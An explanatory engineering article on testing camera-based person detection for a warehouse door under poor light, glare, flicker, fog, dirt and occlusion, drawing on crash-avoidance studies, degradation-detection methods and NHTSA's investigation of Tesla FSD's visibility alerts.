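In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs from 2023 for IIHS. They ran 167 trials at 40 kilometres an hour, varying an adult dummy's clothing and the light on the crossing. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. The researchers stopped testing a condition early if a car clearly failed or succeeded, so these percentages don't estimate the risk on the road.

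The next table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives the average reduction in speed on low beams. A full stop counts as 100%.

| Car and light on the crossing | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Black with reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
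| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Subaru stopped completely in every trial except one, in which the dummy wore the strips at 10 lux. Neither of the other cars slowed for the strips, although both had braked for plain black clothing in at least some light. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected the strips as separate pieces rather than a whole person. All three cars used cameras and two also had radar, so at least one of the two that did badly had radar. A second sensor doesn't help if the car still needs the camera to recognise a person before it brakes.

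AAA repeated its tests with the dummy in a high-visibility shirt and trousers with reflective material. In daylight the outfit did not make the results worse. At night the Accord avoided the dummy in two of five runs without the outfit, but hit it at full speed in all five with it. The Malibu improved from avoiding the dummy in one run to avoiding it in three, and the Model 3 improved from four to five. The Camry again avoided it every time. High-visibility clothing therefore has no predictable effect, so the owner has to test the vests that the warehouse's staff actually wear. If the installer mounts a lamp next to the camera, the reflective strips will send its light straight back into the lens.

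### Sudden changes of light and flicker

When a car leaves a tunnel, its camera is still set for the dark, and the picture turns white until the exposure adjusts. Opening the loading-bay door on a sunny morning can cause the same problem. If the exposure takes half a second to adjust, someone walking in covers 70 centimetres before the picture is usable.

Earlier pictures can help the model through such a moment. AutoVLA uses the current picture and three from the previous 1.5 seconds. When Guo and Song added strong glare to all four, its collision rate rose from 16.1% to 20.9%. When only the current picture had glare, the rate was 16.6%, not a significant increase. A simulated tunnel exit also gave 16.6%. But earlier pictures can't help with a person who wasn't in them, so the door test should include someone who steps into view just as the picture turns white. The ultrasonic sensor would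 detect that person anywhere in its cone.

Flicker can produce dark pictures even in a well-lit bay. Lamps on a 50-hertz mains supply can brighten and dim 100 times a second, and some LED lamps go fully dark in each cycle. If such a lamp is on for three milliseconds in every ten and the camera's exposure lasts two milliseconds, half of the possible starting times for the exposure give a completely dark picture.

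The dark pictures may also come in long runs. A camera that takes ten pictures a second starts each exposure at almost the same point in the lamp's cycle. If the lamp flickers at 100.04 hertz, that point takes 25 seconds to drift through a full cycle, so the camera records about 12 seconds of dark pictures followed by about 12 seconds of lit ones. A short test could fall entirely within the lit period. An exposure of exactly ten milliseconds, or a multiple of ten, avoids the problem because it collects nearly the same amount of light whenever it starts. Flicker has no effect on an ultrasonic sensor, and it is too fast for an infrared motion sensor to register as movement.

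### Fog, smoke, rain and snow

Fog dims the light from an object and adds light of its own. In the standard model, which Guo and Song used to create artificial fog, the brightness of a pixel is

I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

J is the brightness of the object without fog, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance and β the density of the fog. The share of light that gets through is t, which falls quickly with distance. If visibility means the distance at which t drops to 5%, fog with a visibility of 100 metres lets through 22% of the light from an object 50 metres away, but 89% from a floor four metres away. Outdoor fog that endangers a car would therefore hardly affect the door's camera. Steam from a cleaning machine can reduce visibility to four metres, which lets through only 5% of the light from the floor.

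The effect of fog varies between tests. In real fog, the average scores of Mahin and colleagues' detectors fell by at most 3%, but their scores for detecting people fell by 9% to 13%. In Guo and Song's artificial fog, AutoVLA's collision rate rose from 16.1% to 20.2%, and Qwen-Drive's rose by 8.7 percentage points from 2.4%. On about 600 other scenes that Guo and Song had set aside for a final comparison, however, fog did not significantly raise either model's rate, so the effect evidently depends on the scenes as well as the fog.

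The old ultrasonic sensor would probably work in thin fog or smoke. Much of a person's body heat also passes through fine smoke to an infrared sensor, but dense water fog absorbs and scatters that heat.

Rain and snow put streaks or flakes in front of the scene, and a wet floor reflects the lamps. Mahin and colleagues found that scores for people fell by 21% to 27% in rain and 1% to 11% in snow. *RESOLVE* (2026), which describes a dataset from roadside lidar units, reports that raindrops also weaken lidar's laser echoes and shorten its range, so even a high-resolution unit may miss objects close by. At night, lidar's results were generally more stable than those of cameras.

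*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews 56 sources on monitoring road junctions. It includes work with fixed sensors, which are more like a door's camera than a car's camera is. It concludes that lidar tracks road users better than cameras alone, but loses range in heavy rain, fog and snow. Cameras perform worst in glare, shadow and low light.

Very bad weather can weaken every sensor at once. Seeing Through Fog (2020) was an early dataset for studying this. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) sorted K-Radar's camera, lidar and radar recordings, which cover seven kinds of weather, by how much of the camera's picture the weather had blocked. They compared two lidar-and-radar detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF, with versions that also used the camera. The table gives bird's-eye-view average precision for cars.

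| Detector | Clear picture | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with camera | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |

Adding the camera raised scores when its picture was clear but lowered them when the picture was blocked. Lidar and radar also did much worse in the recordings with a fully blocked picture, because snow or rain that covers a lens also weakens their echoes. Park and colleagues then trained part of the network to estimate which pixels were reliable. With a fully blocked picture, this brought L4DR's score back to 59.0 and 3D-LRF's to 38.4, almost exactly what they scored without a camera.

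In *DinoRADE* (2026), the performance of radar alone stayed fairly constant in all weather, and adding a camera helped mainly in normal and overcast conditions. But pedestrians made up only 1.6% of the training examples in normal weather, and the rain examples had none, so these results mostly concern vehicles.

### Dirt and water on the lens

Dirt on a lens is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a soft dark patch, while a drop of water bends the light and smears what lies behind it. When Guo and Song placed a blurred patch covering about a third of the picture over the road user, AutoVLA's collision rate rose from 16.1% to 20.9%, compared with 16.9% when the same patch was elsewhere. AutoVLA apparently treated the hidden area as empty road. In 92% of the scenes where only the patch over the road user led to a collision, it planned to drive further than with the clean picture, by 5.4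 metres on average.

Qwen-Drive slowed down instead, which protected it fairly well by day but not at night. Guo and Song added the same patch to real night-time recordings and compared the two positions. When the patch covered the road user, the collision rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than in the other position by day, and 9.0 points higher at night. Separate tests of dirt in daylight and darkness without dirt would have missed most of this effect.

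*A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) points out that software can only partly make up for a dirty lens, and proposes keeping rain off the lens with compressed air. The door's owner needs to know how dirty the camera's window can get before the system misses people, because that determines how often to clean it. The old sensors got dirty too, and a film of water weakens the body heat reaching an infrared sensor. But each sensor had its own window, so a splash on one often left the other clear.

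### Hidden people and objects close to the camera

If one object completely hides another, the picture contains no information about the hidden one. Suppose the camera hangs four metres up and the far edge of a two-metre-high stack of boxes is 1.5 metres to one side. The stack hides anything up to 90 centimetres tall in a strip about 80 centimetres wide behind it, which could include a crouching worker. The infrared sensor, mounted in the same place, would also miss that worker. The ultrasonic sensor would stop the door if the stack stood in its cone, because it responds to both boxes and people. The camera's distance output can also stop the door for the stack, but only if the software measures distance outside the outlines of people.

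A camera with a 90-degree field of view mounted four metres above the floor covers a width of eight metres at floor level, but only one metre at a distance of 50 centimetres. A forklift that raises a metre-wide load to 50 centimetres below the camera therefore blocks the whole image. The load is probably out of focus, and the training images may contain nothing like it. An ultrasonic sensor with a minimum range of 26 centimetres would detect the load and stop the door.

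### Where the camera does better

A fair test also includes the conditions in the inventory where the old sensors fail but a camera usually works, such as a person standing still, air as warm as skin, or thick, soft clothing.

In *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), radar located objects precisely and rain hardly affected it, but it had considerable trouble following small or closely grouped objects such as pedestrians. The camera filled many of these gaps. However, when the radar detected an object that wasn't there, the combined system reported it as a person. If the owner adds a radar, tests at the door with two workers walking side by side and with a worker beside a metal trolley would check for similar problems.

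### Running the test

Every condition that the inventory lists as defeating a sensor becomes a test for both the old sensors and the camera, and so does every undeclared function. Conditions specific to the site, such as low sun through the opening in winter, also need tests. If the old sensors are still in place, the owner can record their outputs during the same trials and compare the two systems directly.

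Each condition needs several levels of severity, defined by measurements that someone else could reproduce, such as lux at the floor or the share of the picture that dirt covers. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a toolkit for testing cameras that robots use to find their position, simulates dirt at four levels, from 15 to 150 particles. It also increases rain and dirt together, from light rain with 15 particles to extreme rain with 150.

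Tests need to include the middle levels of difficulty, because in real conditions a system that passes at the worst level can still do worse at an easier one. The Honda CR-V slowed by 95% for a dummy in white at 10 lux but by only 62% in the brighter light of 20 lux. The scores of four detectors in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) did fall steadily as damage to the pictures increased, but that damage was artificial.

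The owner can then test combinations of conditions, starting with those that occur together on site. Rain often comes with a wet lens and a dark sky, while dense steam and low sun may never coincide.

Some faults are hard to stage physically, so engineers inject them into the data. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit simulates sensor faults at four severity levels and can switch a fault on for a set run of images. It labels every image with the kind of fault, the part affected and the severity, so the tester knows when the fault began and can measure how long the system took to respond. The toolkit has no routines for ultrasonic sensors. For the door, an engineer could replay an hour of recorded video and freeze the picture or delay it by half a second at known times.

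Engineers can also inject errors into the information the model passes to the controller. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) did this in 9,661 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights and compared them with 8,695 normal ones. Missed objects, blind regions, objects that didn't exist, delays and errors in direction all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A gradual error in position did not significantly raise those odds, but it reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle. Counting only collisions would have missed that effect, so the door test should also record how close the door came to the person.

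Injecting errors into the model's outputs shows whether the rest of the system can tolerate them. If an engineer sets the person output to "no person", the distance output should still stop the door. This test can't show how often such an error happens or whether its cause would also corrupt the distance output, which requires tests that change the light or obstruct the lens.

On every trial, the owner should record all the outputs at the same moment, along with the command to the door relay. Testing the person output and the distance output separately gives a miss rate for each but doesn't show how often both miss together. In at least some trials, the light output must control the lamps. If the tester switches them on by hand, a wrong light reading can't do any harm, so the test won't reveal one of the new door's main weaknesses.

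Testers have to write down the limits for passing and the rules for discarding a trial before the first trial. AAA repeated a run only if the car or the dummy strayed outside set tolerances, such as 1.6 kilometres an hour for the car's speed. Without such a rule, testers may be tempted to blame a miss on their own error and try again.

### How artificial damage differs from real damage

Researchers rely on artificially degraded images partly because real examples are scarce. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) describes the shortage of data as an obstacle to all work on dirty lenses. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds scratches, rain, dirt and soiling to existing driving images. It simulates water on the lens with directional blur and randomly placed drops, at three strengths.

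With artificial damage, testers can show the same person in the same place with and without it, while everything else stays the same. But the software adds the damage after the camera has taken the picture. Real mud also darkens the image overall, so the automatic exposure brightens the rest and may wash out a worker in a yellow vest. The mud might also lower the light reading and switch on the lamps. Mud added to a recording has none of these side effects, which are how one cause can affect several outputs.

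Tests with artificial and real rain can give very different results. In Guo and Song's study, artificial rain left AutoVLA's collision rate almost unchanged. In 186 real rain scenes without artificial damage, the rate was 35.5%, compared with 15.7% in 842 real daytime scenes. Qwen-Drive's rate was lower in real rain (1.1%) than by day (3.5%). Neither comparison isolates the effect of the water, because roads and traffic also differed. Artificial damage is most useful for finding weak spots cheaply, and the owner should confirm each one with real water, dirt and darkness before deciding whether the door passes.

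### A test matrix for the loading-bay door

The door should not move during these tests. With the motor disconnected, real people can stand under the opening while the tester records whether the relay receives a stop command. Real people are also better subjects than standard dummies, which Kidd and Spivey warn may encourage designers to tune their systems too narrowly. The levels below are illustrative.

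| Condition | How to stage it | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Too little light | Dim the lamps after sunset | 50, 10 and 2 lux at the floor |
| Glare | Shine a forklift's headlights across the opening | Beside the person, behind the person, into the lens |
| Sudden change | Uncover the opening on a bright day while the bay is dim | Person enters 2, 1 and 0 seconds later |
| Flicker | Run each type of lamp on its own for several minutes | Shortest, usual and longest exposure |
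| Steam | Run the cleaning machine | A test card on the floor loses 25%, 50% and 75% of its contrast |
| Rain | Spray water across the opening and wet the floor | Light, moderate and heavy |
| Dirt or mist | Fix a spotted or misted film over the window | 10%, 30% and 50% of the picture, over the person and elsewhere |
| Hidden person | Stack boxes beside the threshold | A quarter, half and three quarters of the person hidden |
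| Close object | Raise a load beneath the camera | 2, 1 and 0.5 metres below it |

Each level needs tests with people walking, standing still and crouching, dressed in turn in a navy jacket, a yellow vest with reflective strips and a thick fleece. Testing every pair of conditions at the middle level would add 36 combinations, so the owner may have to start with the pairs that are likely to occur on site.

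Suppose the owner begins with dusk and a misted window, and runs 100 trials in each of four conditions with a worker in a navy jacket. The lamps stay under the control of the light output. These results are invented:

| Condition | Person output misses | Distance output misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Lamps wrongly stay off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, clean window | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
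| Dusk, clean window | 5 | 6 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Daylight, misted window | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Dusk, misted window | 42 | 36 | 33 | 15 | 45 |
| All 400 trials | 56 | 48 | 40 | 7 | 52 |

Across the 400 trials, the person output detected 86% of people and the distance output 88%, which means they missed 56 and 48 people respectively. The door stops if either output detects someone, so it fails to stop only when both miss. If the misses were independent, this would happen in about seven trials, but it happened in 40. Another product could have the same average scores with no joint misses, and its door would have stopped in every trial.

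The last column helps explain the joint misses. As in the earlier example, a lorry's headlights keep the lamps off, and mist makes this more likely by scattering the headlight beams across the picture. The tester can check this by repeating the dusk trials with the lamps forced on. If most of the joint misses disappear, a separate photocell may improve safety more than a better network would.

An average can also hide a failure because it mixes different kinds of object. In fog, one of Mahin and colleagues' networks had a slightly higher average score, even though its score for people fell by 10%. Its score for buses rose, but the fog pictures contained only 23 buses. The owner should therefore set a separate pass limit for detecting people in each condition. If the limit is no joint misses in 100 trials, this door passes only in daylight with a clean window, and even that result supports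 only the claim that the joint miss rate is below about 3%.

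## Checking whether the system can tell that its camera is blind

In the invented trials at dusk with a misted window, the door failed to stop for 33 of 100 people. A better network might miss fewer, but a simpler remedy is for the controller to detect the mist and hold the door open until someone wipes the window. If it does this in time, the mist delays a delivery instead of leading to an injury. The part of the system that detects when its own sensing has become unreliable is called degradation detection.

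The old door needed such a monitor less, because when its infrared sensor failed silently, the ultrasonic sensor still stopped the door for anyone in its cone. With a single camera, the monitor may be the only protection left while the picture is bad.

### Why a monitor can fail together with the camera

Most monitors use the picture the camera already delivers, because this needs no extra hardware. If the camera has frozen on a picture of an empty bay, a program that measures brightness and sharpness finds nothing wrong, and the person output shows nobody even if someone has since entered the bay.

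Engineers often train encoders on artificially blurred and hazy pictures so that the outputs stay steady in bad conditions. This training can also weaken a monitor that is just another head on the shared encoder, because the better the encoder becomes at ignoring mist, the less information about it may reach the monitor.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm in 90 of the 100 trials with dusk and mist. If its misses were independent of the other outputs' misses, it would miss about three of the 33 trials in which the door failed to stop for a person. But a thin film might hide a navy jacket yet leave the picture sharp enough to pass the monitor's check. In the worst case, all ten trials without an alarm are among the 33 failures. The owner therefore needs to know what share of those failures the monitor catches, which can be much lower than the share of misted pictures it recognises.

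### Six ways to detect a degraded picture

The simplest monitors measure image quality, such as the average brightness, the share of pixels at their maximum value and the sharpness. One common measure of sharpness compares the brightness I of each pixel with that of its four neighbours:

L = I(left) + I(right) + I(above) + I(below) − 4I

Sharp edges produce large positive and negative values, so L varies widely across the picture. Mist smooths the edges and reduces the variance of L. The calculation is fast and needs no training, but a bare concrete floor has so few edges that the variance is low even through a clean window. Independent random noise with variance σ² in each pixel also adds 20σ² to the variance of L, so a dark, noisy picture can score as sharper than a bright one.

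A fixed camera makes this easier, because its background hardly changes. The owner can paint test patches on the floor around the threshold and have the software check their contrast. The patches should be only about 10% darker than the floor, like the navy jacket in the earlier example, because black and white patches would remain visible long after the jacket had disappeared. The software should compare that difference with the noise in single pixels, because an average over the whole patch could still look normal in light too poor to show a person's outline. If a pallet covers a patch, the check fails, but this mistake is harmless because the door stays open.

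A small lamp at the edge of the view can test timing as well. The controller makes it blink in a changing pattern and checks that the same pattern appears in the picture without delay. A frozen picture, a blocked lens or a half-second lag would cause a mismatch. But the test doesn't show whether the network recognises people, and the lamp may shine through mist that hides a jacket.

A soiling classifier is a network trained on pictures in which annotators have marked dirt and water drops. It maps the affected areas of the picture. This is useful because Guo and Song found that a patch of dirt did more harm when it covered a road user than when it was elsewhere. With the map, the door's controller could ignore a splash in the corner of the picture but stop the door for one over the threshold. However, real examples of dirty lenses are scarce, and the classifier may treat something it has never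 seen, such as a spider's web, as part of the scene.

Another approach uses the model's own uncertainty. If a network assigns probabilities pᵢ to the possible answers, their entropy measures how undecided it is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If a network gives "person" a probability of 0.55 and "floor" 0.45, the entropy H is 0.69. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, H is only 0.06. Engineers can also run several networks and measure how much they disagree. Neither method helps much with the most dangerous error, because a network may confidently classify a dark picture as empty floor, and several networks can agree on the same wrong answer. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, the errors of two networks were most strongly correlated on the images where both were most confident.

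Detection of unfamiliar inputs compares each new picture with the training pictures. A typical method takes the encoder's description z of every training picture and calculates the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ. The distance D of a new picture from the average is then

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

A deviation counts more in directions where the training pictures varied little. The engineer might set the threshold so that 1% of good pictures exceed it. A completely white picture, or a load raised close to the lens, would probably trigger the alarm. A freshly painted floor might also trigger it, even though people stand out clearly against the paint. A dark bay might pass as familiar because the training set contained many dark pictures, including ones in which the network never learned to find people.

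Software can also check consistency over time. Someone in the middle of the doorway can't vanish between two pictures, so a sudden disappearance suggests a fault. Because of random noise, successive pictures from a working camera almost never match exactly, so an exact match usually means the picture has frozen. Condensation that builds up over an hour changes too little from one picture to the next to notice, so detecting it requires a reference picture taken through a clean window. Consistency checks also can't help with a person the network never detected.

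The remaining method is to check the camera against a different sensor. If the ultrasonic sensor measures an object a metre above the floor while the camera reports a clear path, one of them is wrong, and the controller can stop the door without determining which. A photocell mounted where a lorry's headlights can't reach it could also show that the network's light reading was too high.

| Method | What it can catch at the door | What it is likely to miss | What it shares with the person output |
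|---|---|---|---|
| Image-quality measures | Darkness, thick mist, a white picture | A frozen picture; a thin film | Camera and picture |
| Soiling classifier | Dirt and drops, with their position | Dirt unlike its training examples | Camera, picture and often the encoder |
| Model uncertainty | Borderline scores | A confident "no person" | Camera, picture, network and training data |
| Unfamiliar inputs | A white picture, a load close to the lens | Poor pictures of a familiar kind | Camera, picture, encoder and training data |
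| Consistency over time | A frozen picture, sudden glare | Slow condensation; a person never detected | Camera, picture and often the network |
| Different sensor | A wrong answer from a clear picture | Anything outside the other sensor's range | Possibly power supply and controller |

The cross-check is the least likely to fail together with the camera, because its signal doesn't pass through the lens or the network. But it requires some of the hardware that the vision model was meant to replace. Test patches, a blinking lamp and a check for identical pictures cost little and together detect most camera faults at a fixed door, but they don't detect errors made by the network itself.

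### How sensitive the alarm should be

Every monitor misses some degraded pictures and raises false alarms about some good ones. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. A supplier's figures for both depend on its test pictures and what it counts as degraded. For example, a monitor that catches 99% of pictures obscured by thick mud may catch few of those blurred by a thin film on the lens.

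False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the monitor seems accurate. Suppose the door closes 200 times a day, and the window is badly misted two of those times. A monitor that catches 90% of misted windows and raises an alarm for 5% of clean ones produces about 1.8 real alarms and 9.9 false ones a day. With about five alarms in six false, staff will soon look for a way to switch the monitor off. If it raised an alarm for only 0.1% of clean windows, nine alarms in ten would be real.

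Requiring several bad pictures in a row before raising the alarm filters out brief disturbances, but five pictures take half a second at ten a second. Successive pictures are also much alike, so a reflection that makes one good picture fail the check will probably make the next one fail too. False alarms will therefore be more common than if the pictures were independent, in which case a 5% failure rate for good pictures would produce five failures in a row about three times in ten million.

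The owner can measure both error rates by recording the monitor's output during the tests with occlusion and difficult light. Trials in good conditions give the false-alarm rate. Trials in which the door failed to stop are the most useful for measuring the miss rate. If the monitor raised a timely alarm in all 29 of 29 such trials, the owner could claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 10% of failures of that kind.

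### How early a driver needs a warning

A car on a fast road can't stop at once, so a correct alarm can still come too late. The distance the car needs is

d = v(t₁ + t₂) + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t₁ the time the monitor takes to raise the alarm, t₂ the driver's reaction time and a the deceleration. At 25 metres a second (90 kilometres an hour), a driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds travels 62.5 metres before braking. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 52 metres. Even with an instant alarm, the car therefore needs about 115 metres, which it covers in 4.6 seconds at its original speed. Each second that the monitor takes adds 25 metres.

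The next table shows what happens if the warning comes later and a stationary vehicle blocks the road.

| Distance to the vehicle at the warning | Time to impact without braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 25 metres | 1 second | 90 km/h |
| 50 metres | 2 seconds | 90 km/h |
| 75 metres | 3 seconds | 78 km/h |
| 100 metres | 4 seconds | 48 km/h |
| 115 metres | 4.6 seconds | The car stops in time |

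A warning two seconds before impact comes too late in this example, because the car hits before the driver touches the brake. A distracted driver may need longer than 2.5 seconds to react, and a wet road lengthens the braking distance.

In fog, the car has to slow down before any obstacle comes into view. If the driver can see only 60 metres ahead, the safe speed is 57 kilometres an hour, assuming the same reaction time and braking. A car that braked by itself within half a second could travel at 86, but only if its sensors could detect an obstacle at 60 metres. A car whose camera is blind can't rely on that, so it should start to slow down as soon as the monitor raises the alarm, without waiting for the driver.

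### The US investigation of Tesla

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's system for steering, accelerating and braking under the driver's supervision. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD (PE24031) covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD switched on had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone.

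NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), sent the following month, raised the concern that drivers might not know they were responsible for judging whether conditions suited the system. The agency asked Tesla how many visibility alerts each car gave on the trip that ended in the crash, whether the driver could see or hear them, and how long before the crash the last one came. Its definition of reduced visibility excluded conditions the car can overcome by itself, such as ordinary rain with its wipers or darkness with its headlights.

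NHTSA closed this stage on 18 March 2026 with a summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where the alert was missing or came too late for the driver to react. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The same condition, such as glare, can thus prevent the system from detecting both a vehicle ahead and the fact that its view is impaired.

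Tesla created the monitor when it began to drop radar in mid-2021, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. It began developing an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported to NHTSA a fatal crash from 28 November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. This wording does not establish that the improvement would have prevented those three, and the analysis suggests that the other six would have happened anyway.

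NHTSA closed PE24031 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on the same day. According to the opening summary, NHTSA's second *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one. NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, and the agency typically completes one within 18 months.

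In 2024, NHTSA described the problem as a failure to react properly to poor visibility. By 2026, it described the problem more specifically as a failure of degradation detection to recognise the degraded state and warn the driver. A car that cannot drive safely in dense fog may still be acceptable if it recognises the fog early enough, but that depends entirely on its degradation detection.

### The questions in the July 2026 letter

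On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several would also be good questions for a door supplier. The agency asked how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes before it switches itself off. It also asked which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

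NHTSA requested the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed degradations and correct silences for two versions of the monitor, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It also asked how many training and test examples showed fog, glare or dust. Finally, it asked whether updates since April 2023 that were meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility had made the system miss more real hazards, a trade-off that any alarm threshold involves.

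NHTSA also asked Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and requested any tests of how the change affected safety. A driver who is looking at the road can hear a chime at once but may not notice a silent yellow message. If the driver takes two seconds longer to notice the alert, a car moving at 25 metres a second travels another 50 metres.

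One request concerned "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considered it relevant to design changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and asked for the related messages, test records and safety assessments. The document's contents were not public when Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) appeared that month. Electrek guessed that it showed radar detecting hazards that cameras miss. The document's title fits that guess, but does not show how many cases Tesla examined, which radar it used or what the radar did worse.

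Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for all or part of eight answers, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and unnecessary braking. The extension did not cover the answers on the monitor's error counts, the timing of its alerts or the change of colour and sound.

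NHTSA can't always publish the answers it receives. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire reply, so no public version was available. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) sought the same protection for marked information about eight incidents. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reported that, in a separate case brought by the Washington Post, a federal judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions could stay confidential. Without the versions, outsiders can't compare crashes before and after an update to the monitor.

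### Tesla's position

Tesla disputes that glare blinds its cameras. When an analyst raised glare, fog and dust on an earnings call in April 2025, Elon Musk replied, "Actually it does not blind the camera." He said Tesla uses "direct photon counting" (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). An ordinary camera passes its sensor's readings through an image signal processor, which produces a picture for people to view. Musk said this step washes out the picture and adds noise, so Tesla bypasses it. He said bypassing it lets the car drive almost straight at the sun and see in fog probably slightly better than the average person.

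The explanation is plausible for damage done by processing. A sensor may distinguish 4,096 levels of brightness, while an ordinary processed picture has 256, so the raw readings can keep detail that the picture loses. But some of the damage happens before the sensor produces any readings. A pixel that has reached its maximum can't record more light, and using raw data doesn't remove light scattered by fog or the lens.

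Suppose a pixel receives 1,000 photons from the road, and a person's coat is 10% darker. The difference of 100 photons is about three times the random variation in the count, which is about 32 photons. If glare in the lens adds 10,000 photons to every pixel, the random variation rises to about 105 photons, roughly the same as the difference. The network still receives a reading from every pixel, but the coat is hardly distinguishable from the road.

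Changing the camera data can also affect the monitor, because a threshold suited to processed pictures may be wrong for raw readings. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had adjusted its thresholds for photon counting, whether the nine cars had this capability when they crashed, and whether it would have helped.

Tesla also relies on the driver. It has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, according to Daily Journal's *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. In an email to Tesla, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, noted that the owner's manuals require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and pay constant attention. She asked whether Tesla still stood by this, given its conflicting public statements. The July 2026 letter quoted 15 examples for Tesla to assess, including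 a post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

An attentive driver can sometimes see the fog or glare without any alert, so the driver is a second way to detect that the camera is blind. But the same fog limits the driver's view, and low sun can dazzle both the driver and the camera. Drivers who believe that the system works in all conditions may also be less attentive when the system most depends on them.

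The Next Web's *NHTSA says the Tesla Model Y is the first car to pass* (2026) reported that the Model Y was the first vehicle to pass the agency's new driver-assistance tests, but the investigation concerns FSD, a more advanced system.

### What nine crashes can and cannot show

The nine crashes are enough to show that the monitor does not always warn the driver in time. They also show that the danger arises in ordinary driving conditions, such as low sun, fog and dust.

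Crash reports can't show how often the monitor fails, because they leave out the occasions when a warning prevented a crash. Suppose a timely warning always prevents one. If conditions blind the cameras 100,000 times and the monitor warns in time on 99% of those occasions, it warns late or not at all on 1,000 of them. A much worse monitor that warned in time on only half of 2,000 occasions would also fail 1,000 times. Either monitor could produce the same nine crashes, having failed in all nine.

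The count is also uncertain. Even if it is complete, nine crashes could arise by chance from a long-run average of anywhere from about four to 17 over the same period. NHTSA believes the count may be incomplete, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such crashes. NHTSA noted in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate inquiry, that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened.

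We also can't tell from the nine crashes whether radar would have prevented them. That would require a comparison fleet with radar, driving in similar conditions with otherwise similar software. NHTSA describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras in all 3.2 million vehicles, so none of them can serve as that comparison. Even with a comparison fleet, there would be few crashes to compare. If the same number of radar cars had driven just as far in the same fog and glare and had five such crashes, the camera cars would have had nine of the 14. If the two fleets were equally safe, the camera cars would still have nine or more of the 14 crashes about one time in five.

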